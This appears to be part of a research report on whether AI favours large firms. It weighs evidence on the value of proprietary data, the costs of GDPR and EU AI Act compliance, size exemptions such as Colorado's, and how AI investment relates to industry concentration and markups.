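The first model answers more questions, but 59 of its 959 answers are wrong, and a reviewer may have to check them all to find the errors. The second leaves 178 questions for staff to research, but staff can see which ones they are. A firm with plenty of reviewers might prefer the first model, while a firm with none to spare might be safer with the second. Public test results are free to firms of every size and can help them draw up a shortlist, but they don't show how many of a particular firm's questions each model would get right.

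## Data: what owning more of it is worth

A few hundred past cases are usually enough to test an AI system on one kind of task, so a firm with a million can't test it much better than a firm with a few hundred. The usual argument that large firms benefit from their data is about prediction. An online shop with more customers records more purchases, so it can better predict what each customer will want and make better recommendations. Those attract more customers, who produce more data.

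### How strong is the feedback?

Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2018) made an early version of this argument in *Big data in finance and the growth of large firms*, although in their model the data is analyzed by investors rather than by the firm itself. Large firms do more business and have longer histories, so they produce more data. As computers get faster, investors can forecast large firms' prospects more accurately. Investors then see these firms as less risky and supply cheaper capital, which helps the firms grow.

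Later work considers firms that learn from their own data. In the model from *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues, 2019), large firms pull ahead because they generate more data and experiment more. But a small firm that uses data well can overtake a traditional firm if it can pay for an initial period of growing at a loss.

The feedback between data and customer growth may be weak or strong. Suppose a shop gains 100 customers, and their data improves its recommendations enough to attract another 10. Those 10 attract one more, and growth stops at about 111. If the first 100 instead attract 90, those 90 attract 81, and so on, the shop ends up with 1,000 new customers. Weak feedback is more likely if people choose the shop mainly for its prices or delivery times.

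How a firm uses its data also matters. PYMNTS's *Economists Challenge the ‘Data Equals Power’ Narrative*, based on an interview with the economists de Cornière and Taylor, explains that a firm may build a lasting lead by using data to improve its products, but that using data to get more money out of its customers may drive them away and slow its growth.

*The Macroeconomics of Data* (Asriyan and Kohlhas, 2026) found that American firms' expectations have become substantially more accurate since the early 2000s, and that this improvement is closely linked to firm size. This fits the feedback argument, but accurate forecasts may also help firms grow in the first place, and large firms can afford more analysts. In their model, better information makes firms more efficient but also helps them charge some customers more than others, so firms gain more from it than society does.

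### Four times the data for half the error

Each additional record usually improves a prediction less than the one before. In the standard case, the error in an estimated average falls with the square root of the number of records, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

Suppose a shop's weekly sales of a product vary around a stable average, with a standard deviation (the typical variation) of 20 units. If the shop estimates that average from n past weeks of sales, the typical error is 20/√n. The typical error in a forecast of next week's sales is larger, 20 × √(1 + 1/n), because sales would vary from week to week even if the shop knew the average exactly.

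| Past weeks of sales | Error in the estimated average | Error in the forecast for next week |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.0 units | 20.4 units |
| 100 | 2.0 units | 20.1 units |
| 400 | 1.0 unit | 20.0 units |

A shop with 16 times as much data estimates the average four times as accurately, but its forecast for next week improves by less than 2 percent. To do much better, it would need a different kind of information, such as the weather or a competitor's prices.

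*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) found that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved as it collected more weeks of sales data for that product, but with diminishing returns. Selling more products of the same type mostly didn't improve the forecasts. Forecasts also improved over time for reasons other than the amount of data, which suggests that Amazon's methods were getting better.

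Bajari was Amazon's chief economist at the time, and outsiders cannot check the company's private data. The study also covers only one firm, so it doesn't show how much worse a small shop would do. But it suggests that a long history with one product, which a small shop can have, is worth more than a huge catalog.

Large firms can partly avoid diminishing returns by asking narrower questions. A firm with 16 times as much data as a competitor can make a separate estimate for each of 16 groups of customers, and each can be as accurate as the competitor's single estimate for all its customers. The benefit depends on how differently the groups behave, and is almost nothing if they are all alike.

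### When more data makes a firm worse off

More raw data can leave a firm knowing less if it doesn't have enough AI, according to a model by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026) in *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?* Firms in the model use AI to turn raw data into knowledge, and additional data overloads those without enough AI. They call this effect "informational entropy".

In a hypothetical example, two accounting firms search old records for cases that resemble a new client's problem. The first has 1,000 records, of which 100 are relevant. The second has those records plus 9,000 more, but only 90 of the additional records are relevant.

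| Relevant cases found | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read 500 records at random | 50 | About 10 |
| AI reads every record | 100 | 190 |
| Staff read 500, using an index of relevant cases | 100 | 190 |

Without AI or an index, the firm with more records finds fewer relevant cases, because the additional records are mostly irrelevant and its staff can't tell which ones to skip. AI that reads every record finds 180 more relevant cases at that firm and 50 more at the other. This matches the first prediction of Mihet and colleagues, that better AI disproportionately benefits firms with a lot of data.

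The last row corresponds to their second prediction, that processed data can substitute for computing power. A firm that is given a good index can do without the AI, so processed data helps firms with little AI compete.

### Cheap computing and the transformer

Mihet and colleagues tested these predictions on data from 2000 to 2023 using two events. In 2006 Amazon launched Amazon Web Services (AWS), which lets firms rent computing power over the internet instead of buying machines. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Mihet and colleagues assume that both events happened for reasons unrelated to the prospects of the firms in the study.

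Both predictions held. As *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) summarizes the results, cheaper computing favored large, data-intensive firms with access to AI, while the transformer helped small firms that used less AI.

Like the Irish study of AI adopters, such a test compares how much each group changed. If growth picks up more at data-rich firms than at others after 2006, the difference counts as the effect of AWS. This is right only if nothing else in those years helped data-rich firms more than others.

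Cheap computing is worth more to a firm that has a lot of data to process, although renting computers might be expected to help small firms most. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* gives the example of a bank that wants a customer service chatbot. The bank has to adapt a model to its private data and obtain computers to run it, and both are fixed costs. Cloud computing removes the second, but the bank still has to have the data and prepare it.

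Ready-made software seems to work differently. *Scaling up to the cloud* (2024) found that, among cloud services, only software delivered over the internet was linked to a larger growth advantage for smaller firms. This roughly matches the theory of Mihet and colleagues, because such software comes with much of the processing already done. But the link held only for smaller firms that already had complementary computing capabilities.

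Other events could explain part of the AWS result. The financial crisis began a year after the launch, and large firms may have survived it better because they had more cash and easier credit. Smartphones spread in the same years and produced a lot of data for firms that could collect it. Firms also take time to learn cloud computing. *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies*, which covers nearly 100,000 firms, found that firms used it 33 percent more efficiently after a year and that their efficiency took four years to level off. A firm that joined AWS at its launch would have been learning throughout the crisis, so the effects of learning and of the crisis are hard to separate.

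The date of the second event is less clear. In 2017 the transformer was a research result that few small firms could use directly. They may have benefited early on from better translation and search, but ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, about a year before the data ends. Between those dates, the pandemic pushed many small businesses online. Firms that start out behind in a technology also often catch up without any particular event. The result for small firms is therefore weaker evidence about today's AI than the 2017 date suggests. Today's models are far better than those of 2023, so the effect could now be much larger.

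An earlier version of the study, *Is It AI or Data That Drives Firm Growth?* (2025), presented the same two tests as evidence about growth, while the published version is about market power. The difference matters because a firm can grow by serving customers better without gaining any power to raise prices. The effect on whole industries may also differ from the effect on individual firms. In the model of Firooz and colleagues, concentration eventually falls as AI spreads, even if firms can combine AI with their own data.

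### KPMG's archive

KPMG's migration assistant combines a product anyone can buy with records that competitors can't buy. According to Castellacci, the records show which customizations tend to break, which conversions are safe and what went wrong in the past. The theory of informational entropy would explain why KPMG had to work so hard at choosing documents. If it had added them all, the irrelevant ones might have made the useful ones harder to find.

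An archive like this is most valuable for rare problems. Suppose a fault occurs in one migration out of 200. A consultancy that has done 20 migrations has about a 10 percent chance of having seen it, while one that has done 1,000 has a 99 percent chance. Both firms will almost certainly have seen a fault that occurs in every second migration, so the larger archive adds little there.

Castellacci's figures for the benefits come from World Economic Forum material that promotes successful uses of AI. They may be accurate, but a collection of successes leaves out similar projects that failed, and the 90 minutes saved each day is the consultants' own estimate.

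The figures also combine the effects of the assistant and the archive. Errors fell by half. If SAP's assistant alone would have cut them by 40 percent, the archive contributed only 10 of the 50 points, and a competitor without an archive could get most of the benefit by buying the assistant. If the assistant alone would have cut errors by 10 percent, the archive contributed most of the gain. KPMG could separate the two effects by running the assistant on the same tasks with and without the archive.

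KPMG's advantage also depends on whether others can get similar records. Another large consultancy probably has its own, and SAP could in principle pool what its customers have learned. Gans (2024), in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that firms' ability to trade data with each other will be a key factor in whether market power emerges and lasts. Records like KPMG's look difficult to trade because the firm has little reason to sell to competitors, the documents may contain clients' secrets, and privacy law restricts the sharing of personal data.

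### When general models replace private data

OpenAI released ChatGPT before Google released a comparable chatbot, even though Google had far more data about its users. ICLE, a policy group that disputes the feedback argument, uses generative AI as its test case. ChatGPT's success is good evidence that a company could build a leading general model without huge amounts of customer data. It is weaker evidence about firms that use AI, because their questions often concern their own customers and records.

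General models replace private data when the data mainly teaches a skill that others have already described publicly. Suppose the large accounting firm had used 300,000 old letters to train a system to write clearly about tax. A subscription now gives the 12-person firm the same ability, so the letters have lost most of their value for that purpose. *The Headless Firm* makes a similar prediction about AI tools that firms build themselves. But the records can stay useful after the tool is replaced, because the large firm can give the same letters to a better model when one comes out.

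The letters also contain facts that no general model could learn from public sources, such as what the firm told a client in 2019 and why. Better models make these facts more valuable because the models can find them in an archive nobody had time to read. They can also use messy records, so a small firm may no longer need to pay somebody to sort its files first.

Knowledge outside the firm can matter as much as its own records. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, studied Chinese listed companies from 2016 to 2022 and used patents to measure how far each technical field had been combined with AI. A company's AI capabilities raised productivity more in fields that were better prepared for AI. The extra gain came mainly from advances outside the company, rather than from the company moving into better-prepared fields. In drug discovery,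 they credit progress partly to the growth of large biological databases. A small firm may need less data of its own where such shared resources exist, but the study covers only listed companies and measures patents rather than data.

*Competition in the age of AI*, an OECD working paper, finds signs that generative AI offers opportunities to smaller firms as well as advantages to firms with stronger existing capabilities. Both can be true, because a small firm may already own the data a task needs, and more data helps only with some tasks. To answer a question about a family trust, the 12-person accounting firm needs that family's file, which it already has. The large firm's thousands of other files would add little. They would help much more with a question about which unusual deductions lead to an audit, because the answer depends on rare events across many clients. If tax authorities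 published how often each deduction leads to an audit, the large firm would lose much of that advantage.

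## Compliance: evidence from privacy law and estimates for AI law

Archives like KPMG's often contain personal data, and privacy law limits what a firm can do with it. Compliance may be another fixed cost, which would burden small firms most. Laws written for AI are too new to have produced much evidence, so the closest evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organizations collect, store and use information about people in the EU.

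The EU passed the GDPR in 2016, and regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018. Firms have to keep records of how they use personal data, report breaches, and correct or delete a person's data on request. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The economist Jiménez Hernández points out that the law has no minimum firm size and affects more than 20 million firms.

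Such a law could also favor large firms for a reason other than fixed costs. Customers who can't tell which suppliers obey it may stick to names they know, even if complying costs a small supplier very little. Exempting small firms would therefore remove a cost without making customers trust them more.

### Which suppliers websites kept

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the outside suppliers that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors and host content. The researchers repeatedly loaded more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen about 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4, and sites were more likely to keep the big ones.

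To measure concentration, they added up the squares of all the suppliers' percentage shares of these connections. The total is 10,000 if one supplier has the whole market and close to zero if thousands share it equally. The total rose by 17 percent, from 146 to 171, equivalent to going from 68 equal-sized suppliers to 58. The increase was largest in advertising, at 25 percent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time.

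Fixed costs could explain the increase in concentration if small suppliers couldn't afford to comply and websites dropped them as a legal risk. But a site that wanted fewer suppliers might have kept Google because its advertisements earned more or its name seemed safer. Most of the increase came from suppliers that handle personal data, so legal risk probably mattered. Johnson and colleagues observed which suppliers each site contacted, but not what the suppliers spent on compliance, so they could not separate these explanations.

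By the end of 2018, overall concentration was back to within 1 percent of its earlier level, although advertising was still 6 percent more concentrated. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided the risk was small. Use of outside suppliers had also been growing for years, which could have hidden a lasting effect.

The evidence from other online markets is mixed. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites and estimates that the law had reduced weekly visits by 10 percent after 18 months, with the losses concentrated among the smallest sites. Visitors may have been more willing to accept data collection from sites they knew. However, *Before and after GDPR* (2021) finds no large effect on which companies tracked users of Android apps in Britain.

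### What data costs firms of different sizes

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) examines how ordinary firms' own use of data changed after the GDPR. It uses a large cloud provider's monthly records of how much data customers stored and how much computing they did. The study compares about 16,000 firms that used only European data centers with a similar number that used only American ones. Before the GDPR, storage followed the same trend in both groups. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than the American trend would predict.

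The records don't show what firms spent on compliance, so Demirer and colleagues inferred it from how much data firms stored relative to their computing. They estimated from changes in cloud prices that when the price of data rises by 20 percent, a typical firm stores about 7 percent less for each hour of computing. They therefore treated a European firm that stored 7 percent less per hour of computing than expected as if the GDPR had made its data 20 percent more expensive. The estimated increase averaged 22 percent and was about twice as large for the smallest firms as for the largest.

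| Firms by number of workers | Implied rise in the cost of data |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 29% |
| Second fifth | 27% |
| Middle fifth | 23% |
| Fourth fifth | 19% |
| Largest fifth | 14% |

The 29 percent covers only costs that rise with the amount of data, such as answering requests and securing records. The estimate deliberately excludes fixed costs, so they don't explain the gap. A data protection officer's salary, for example, is the same whether the firm stores one terabyte or ten, so it gives the firm no reason to store less. Adding that salary would presumably widen the gap.

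Fixed costs can still affect these figures indirectly. Suppose a firm can have staff delete a customer's records by hand for €60, or pay €50,000 a year for software that does it for €1. A firm with 5,000 requests a year would spend €300,000 doing them by hand, but €55,000 with the software. A firm with 20 requests would do them by hand for €1,200, so each additional customer who makes a request costs it €60, compared with €1 for the large firm.

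Customers' preference for well-known firms is a weaker explanation here. If clients had moved from small firms to large ones, the small firms would have needed less storage and computing, but the estimate depends on the ratio between the two. Fear of fines is harder to rule out, because a small firm without a lawyer may overestimate its chance of being fined and delete data it could have kept. The estimate would include the effect of that caution as a cost.

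The GDPR had a small effect on total costs because most firms spend little on data. Demirer and colleagues estimate that it raised variable production costs by 0.62 percent in software, 0.16 percent in other services and 0.08 percent in manufacturing. These figures leave out any harm from having less data to learn from, which could matter more to a firm that wants to use AI.

### Lower profits, unchanged sales

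Profits also reflect fixed costs. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, used accounts from about 277,000 patenting firms outside the EU, which must obey the GDPR if they sell to people in the EU. They measured exposure by the share of each industry's consumer sales that went to the EU, and tested whether profits fell more in exposed industries after 2018. Among technology firms, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a 2.1 percent fall in profits and no change in sales.

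Whether small firms lost more depends on how size is measured. When Frey and Presidente divided firms by number of workers, profits fell by about 2 percentage points more at small firms. Dividing them by assets also suggested greater harm at small firms, but dividing them by sales showed no difference. They counted a firm as small if it was below the national average in a database that overrepresents large firms, so the study is weak evidence about a firm with 12 people.

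This is the best evidence of the three for fixed costs. Non-recurring expenses rose by more than a fifth while ordinary operating expenses did not change, and the effect on profits was no longer detectable from 2019. Small firms' sales did not fall, which suggests that customers did not switch to better-known suppliers.

The size of the loss is less certain. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), an earlier version of the study, put the fall in profits at 8 percent. Koski and Valmari compared European and American firms in *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*. Profit margins at data-intensive firms grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less in Europe than in the United States, and small and medium-sized firms did worst. Their data end in 2018, the GDPR's first year, when one-off costs would have been highest.

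### What the AI Act asks of deployers

The GDPR applies to almost any firm with customers or staff in the EU, but the AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among them. Drafting tax letters is not on the list, but if the 12-person accounting firm also used AI to rank job applicants, that system would be high-risk.

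The company that sells the ranking system, as its provider, has most of the duties. It must manage the system's risks; document its design, training data and testing; show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it; and monitor it afterwards. The accounting firm, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, watch for problems, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using AI. Public bodies and some other deployers, including lenders that score people's credit, must also assess the effect on people's rights.

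This division should help small deployers. The provider pays for the documentation once and can spread the cost over all its customers, while the deployer's duties mostly take staff time. But every deployer has to supply that time itself, including a firm that hires one person a year.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The "digital omnibus" amendments of July 2026 postponed them to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) describes a much shorter delay for the transparency rules.

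| Part of the Act | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned uses; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 (literacy duty softened in July 2026) |
| Transparency rules for new systems, such as marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| The same marking rules for systems already on sale; new bans on AI for sexual images of people without their consent and for child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
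| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay, because their absence had made compliance harder than expected. Without shared standards, each provider has to work out for itself what counts as adequate testing, which is easier with a legal department. The EU had considered starting the duties only once the standards were ready, but according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text sets fixed dates instead. Small providers may therefore still have to meet the duties before the standards are finished.

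Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* lists the relief for small and medium-sized firms, which now extends to small mid-caps. These firms can use a simplified form for technical documentation, they get priority access to "sandboxes" where regulators let firms try out new systems, and their maximum fines are lower. The simplified form and sandbox access mainly help firms that build AI.

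For a small deployer, the cap on fines matters more. The maximum fine for breaking a deployer's duties is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for small ones. A 12-person firm with revenue of €2.4 million can therefore be fined at most €72,000.

### What compliance costs per worker

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated in its impact assessment that the rules would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system, which it assumed would cost about €170,000. Proving compliance could cost the provider another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission estimated that the organization using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight. These were forecasts, and lawmakers changed the Act before passing it.

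If each accounting firm uses one such system to rank applicants and spends €6,500 a year on oversight, the cost is €542 per worker at the 12-person firm and €1.30 at the 5,000-person firm. This comparison exaggerates the large firm's advantage because a large firm may use more systems. If it ran 20 high-risk systems, the cost would be €26 per worker. The cost also grows with the number of applicants if oversight means reviewing every decision, as it may in hiring.

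Estimates of the cost of complying with the GDPR vary widely. Demirer and colleagues cite 2018 surveys by the consultancy Accenture and others, with estimates ranging from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones. Other surveys they cite give averages of $3 million, $5.5 million and $13.2 million. The lowest estimate, $1.7 million, would be 70 percent of the 12-person firm's yearly revenue, so the "small" businesses in the surveys must have been much larger. If they had 250 workers and the large ones had 50,000, compliance would have cost $6,800 per worker at the smaller firms and $1,400 at the larger.

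The cloud study implies much lower costs than the surveys do. If both accounting firms spend a total of $180,000 per worker each year, the 0.16 percent estimate for services, adjusted for the difference in data costs by firm size, comes to about $370 per worker at the small firm and $180 at the large one. These figures leave out fixed costs, while the surveys count everything that respondents attributed to the law. Firms that had just hired consultants may also have been more willing to answer a survey about compliance.

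### A size exemption in Colorado

Some lawmakers have tried to spare small firms these costs. Colorado's 2024 AI law covered firms that used AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management program and assess each system's impact. Firms with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the program and the assessments under certain conditions.

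The law never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, which will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that the new law drops all three duties. Firms will instead have to tell people before using an automated system and make a further disclosure if the outcome is unfavorable.

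Published guides disagree about whether the exemption survives. GLACIS (2026) lists it among the provisions the new law removed. LawFuel reports that a conditional exemption survives for employers with 40 or fewer workers, but advises readers to check the text of the law. It adds that the attorney general does not intend to enforce the law for now. An employer with 30 workers may therefore have to pay a lawyer to find out whether it is exempt.

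### For and against exempting small firms

The argument for exempting small firms is that they pay more per worker to protect fewer people. If an impact assessment costs $10,000, a firm that uses AI to judge 20 applicants a year pays $500 per applicant, while a firm that judges 20,000 pays 50 cents. Demirer told MIT Sloan that policymakers may want to exempt firms based on size where they can.

However, a biased system harms the applicants it rejects just as much when the employer is small. Small firms are also so numerous that exempting them would leave many people unprotected. An earlier Colorado bill would have exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees, which by Allen's figures employ 44 percent of American workers. A limit of 50 would exempt nearly as many firms but leave only 27 percent of workers unprotected.

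A limit can also discourage growth. Suppose compliance costs $20,000 a year from the 50th worker onwards, and each new worker adds $8,000 to profit. A firm of 49 loses $12,000 a year by hiring one more person and profits only if it hires at least three. It might use a contractor instead, or stop using AI in hiring. The EU's extension of relief to small mid-caps addresses this problem for firms that outgrow the limit of 250 workers, but creates a new limit at 750.

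An exemption may also be worth less to a firm that sells to other businesses. If a bank requires its suppliers to show how they control their AI, a 30-person supplier has to produce the paperwork even if it is legally exempt. The websites that kept Google and dropped its competitors may have judged their suppliers in a similar way. Simplified forms and free templates lower the cost of compliance and still give the supplier documents to show the bank.

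### How much of today's gap compliance can explain

AI law can't explain much of the present gap between large and small firms. Large firms already use AI more in both Europe and the United States, although the EU's high-risk duties are a year away and Colorado's original ones never applied. Even when the EU's duties begin, most small firms that use AI will be using it for low-risk work. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) explains that a firm that drafts documents with Microsoft Copilot counts as using an AI system. In most such cases, though, the firm's main duty is to support its staff's AI literacy.

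Privacy law already applies to firms that put customers' data into AI systems, and it may explain part of the gap between large and small firms in Europe. Its measured effect on total costs is under 1 percent, but that figure excludes fixed costs and lost opportunities.

Worries about the law could hold small firms back more than their legal duties do. About half of the non-users in the OECD's survey of small firms had such worries. An owner who doesn't know the law can't tell that a chatbot for drafting letters carries few obligations. In the earlier example, a lawyer's review of the subscription contract cost the 12-person firm $500 per worker, which could easily be more than it would spend to comply with the AI Act. Clear official guidance on common low-risk uses would remove much of that cost without exempting anyone.

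A better test will come in December 2027, when the duties for high-risk AI begin. If compliance holds small firms back, they should then fall behind large firms in using AI for hiring and lending, but not for letters and marketing.

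## Market concentration: industry figures and a model

If large firms adopt AI more often than small ones and gain more from it, they should take a growing share of their industries' sales. American industries that invested more in AI did become more concentrated between 2010 and 2018, but in data for 2019 to 2025 that link is close to zero. One economic model predicts that concentration will fall as AI spreads further. The prediction is plausible, but its timing depends on some fragile assumptions.

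### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. The study of website suppliers used this index. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of sales, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If five percentage points then move from the smallest firm to the largest, the shares become 45, 30, 20 and 5, and the index rises to 3,350. A simpler measure is the top firm's share of sales, which rises from 40 to 45 percent in this example.

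Both measures depend on which firms the data include. Suppose these four companies are the only ones in their industry listed on a stock exchange and make half its sales, while thousands of tiny unlisted firms make the rest. The index for the whole industry is then about 750. If AI helped the unlisted firms double their sales, that index would fall to about 330, but an index that covers only listed companies would stay at 3,000.

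### AI specialists and growth from 2010 to 2018

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measured a firm's AI investment by the share of its workers whose résumés showed AI skills. Their main results cover 1,052 American listed companies outside the technology sector. Companies where that share rose by one standard deviation more between 2010 and 2018 had about 19.5 percent more growth in sales and 18 percent more in employment.

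The extra sales growth was close to zero for the smallest third of companies in each sector, 18 percent for the middle third and 20 percent for the largest. Medium-sized firms also shared in the productivity gains in the European study. But even the smallest third are listed companies, so these results provide little evidence about a 12-person accounting firm.

Babina and colleagues found that companies investing in AI had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and that their sales took two to three years to respond. This makes it less likely that fast-growing companies were simply hiring more AI specialists. The researchers also used companies' recruiting ties before 2010 to universities with strong AI research as an instrument, since companies with those ties could more easily hire AI graduates when demand later took off. Such companies may recruit better graduates in general, so the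 researchers adjusted for ties to top-ranked universities and to strong computer science departments. With all adjustments, this method gave an even larger estimate, 32 percent more sales growth.

The growth seems to have come from new products. Companies with more AI investment registered about 13 percent more trademarks and obtained about 23 percent more product patents, but their sales per worker did not change. Studies of labor productivity would therefore miss this growth.

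An increase of one standard deviation in an industry's AI investment was associated with a rise of 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points in the top firm's share of sales and a rise of 120 to 180 points in the concentration index. The lower figures adjust for each industry's initial size and wages and are only weakly significant. Total sales in these industries also grew, so large firms did not gain only at their competitors' expense.

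Babina and colleagues repeated the test with Economic Census data for 2012 to 2017, which include unlisted firms. The rise in the index was larger, and the four biggest firms' combined share also rose. The original result therefore probably did not come from ignoring unlisted firms, although the measure of AI investment still covered only listed ones. The evidence does not show that AI caused the concentration, because industries that invest heavily in AI may differ from others in other ways.

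### The link after 2018

Firooz and colleagues repeated the industry analysis with a different measure, the share of job postings that list AI skills, and extended it to 2025. They also examined markups, or prices relative to costs. The table shows the outcomes associated with growth in AI postings that was one standard deviation higher.

| | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share, industries with at least five listed firms | +8.1 points | +0.1 points (not significant) |
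| Top firm's share, all industries | +5.6 points | −1.8 points (not significant) |
| Concentration index, industries with at least five listed firms | +30% | +0.6% (not significant) |
| Markups, industries with at least five listed firms | +5.3% (weakly significant) | +4.2% |
| Markups, all industries | −0.2% (not significant) | +3.6% |

The later figures rule out a link as strong as 8 points, but they are too imprecise to rule out a weak one. Among industries with at least five listed firms, the true figure for 2019 to 2025 could plausibly be between a fall of 2.4 points and a rise of 2.6. That range includes the 1.4 to 2.2 points that Babina and colleagues found for the earlier period. The two studies measure AI differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the link may have been modest all along.

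Job postings have also become a worse measure of AI use. In 2012, a company that wanted AI usually had to hire somebody to build it, so it would probably post a job, but today a company can subscribe to a chatbot and may never post one. The researchers also added generative AI keywords that they had asked ChatGPT to suggest. These include "workflow automation" and "transformers", which is also the name of electrical equipment, so a power company looking for an electrical engineer might count as investing in AI. Errors like these tend to push an estimated link towards zero even if the true link has not changed.

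Poor measurement can't be the whole explanation, because the same job postings show a clear link with markups after 2018. Firooz and colleagues describe that link as positive throughout, but the results for all industries show no link before 2019. Babina and colleagues also found no change in markups at firms that invested in AI. The link may therefore be fairly new.

A markup 4.2 percent higher means that a firm charges about $125 instead of $120 for goods that cost $100 to produce, or that its costs have fallen and it has kept its price. This need not mean higher profit, because these markups compare sales with the cost of goods sold, which leaves out many overheads. If a firm replaces production workers with software that it records as an overhead, its measured markup rises even if it earns no more.

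### Why concentration might rise and then fall

Firooz and colleagues built a model to explain the changing pattern. In it, firms differ in productivity, and the most productive are the largest. Each firm decides whether to pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. This cost rises with productivity, but sales rise faster, so the largest firms adopt first.

When AI gets cheaper, firms that already use it can produce at lower cost and sell more, which raises concentration. Cheaper AI also leads some smaller firms to pay the fixed cost and start using it. These firms win back sales from the large firms, which lowers concentration. The net effect depends on how many firms are close to adopting.

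In a hypothetical industry, one firm sells $400 million a year, three sell $100 million each and 30 sell $10 million each.

| Stage | Share of firms using AI | Largest firm's share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0% | 40.0% |
| The largest firm adopts it and sells 10% more | 3% | 42.3% |
| AI gets cheaper, and the largest firm sells 15% more than at the start | 3% | 43.4% |
| The three medium firms adopt it and sell 15% more | 12% | 41.6% |
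| The 30 small firms adopt it and sell 15% more | 100% | 40.0% |

In the model, concentration peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. Firooz and colleagues compare this with the current US adoption rate of about 18 percent and conclude that concentration should now fall. Concentration also rises and then falls when firms in the model can combine AI with their own data.

AI's effect on markups depends on why its use spreads. If AI itself gets cheaper, every user's costs fall and the average markup keeps rising. If adopting AI gets cheaper, for example because a vendor takes over the integration, the savings go mainly to firms that had not yet done so. The average markup then rises at first but falls once smaller firms, which charge lower markups, gain market share. Since markups and AI use have risen together in the data, the researchers infer that cheaper AI has been the main cause.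 A future fall in concentration might therefore do little for customers.

In the model, subsidizing firms that use AI by about 3 percent of their revenue also has a modest estimated benefit, equivalent to 0.35 percent more consumption. The subsidy would lower concentration by leading smaller firms to adopt AI, though it would raise the average markup.

### How reliable is the 15 percent peak?

The paper is still marked as an incomplete draft, and the adoption rate at which concentration peaks may depend heavily on how concentration is measured. The main results use the sales share of the top 10 percent of firms. The largest firms adopt AI first, so once more than 10 percent of firms use it, every new adopter comes from outside the top group and takes sales from it. A peak not far above 10 percent is therefore unsurprising. The researchers found the same rise and fall for the top 1 percent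 of firms, but that group's share may peak at a different adoption rate.

The model's settings were chosen to match American data, including the 18 percent adoption rate, but only 15.2 percent of firms in the finished model use AI. That puts the simulated economy almost exactly at its own peak. The Census rate has since risen to 24.6 percent, which makes it more likely that the real economy is past any such peak. Surveys that define AI use more broadly find rates of 70 percent or more, but those aren't comparable to the model's rate, which is based on the Census Bureau's definition.

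The timing is a bigger problem. If concentration peaks at 15 percent adoption, more AI should have raised it while adoption was below that level. In September 2025, even the Census Bureau's largest size class averaged only about 13 percent. The model therefore predicts a positive link for nearly all of 2019 to 2025, but the data show none. The Census question was narrow at the time and probably missed many users, so true adoption may have passed 15 percent earlier. But if so, the 18 percent figure that the researchers used to set up the model was measured differently from the history they want it to explain.

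The basic version of the model also assumes that AI lowers costs by the same percentage at every firm that adopts it. This is doubtful if many small adopters have only a cheap chat subscription. If the 30 small firms in the invented industry sell only 5 percent more after adopting AI, instead of 15 percent, the largest firm's share ends at 41.1 percent instead of 40. If the large and medium firms also connect AI to their records and raise their gain to 20 percent, the largest firm's share stays at 41.6 percent, and the last wave of adoption does not reduce concentration.

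### AI that sets prices

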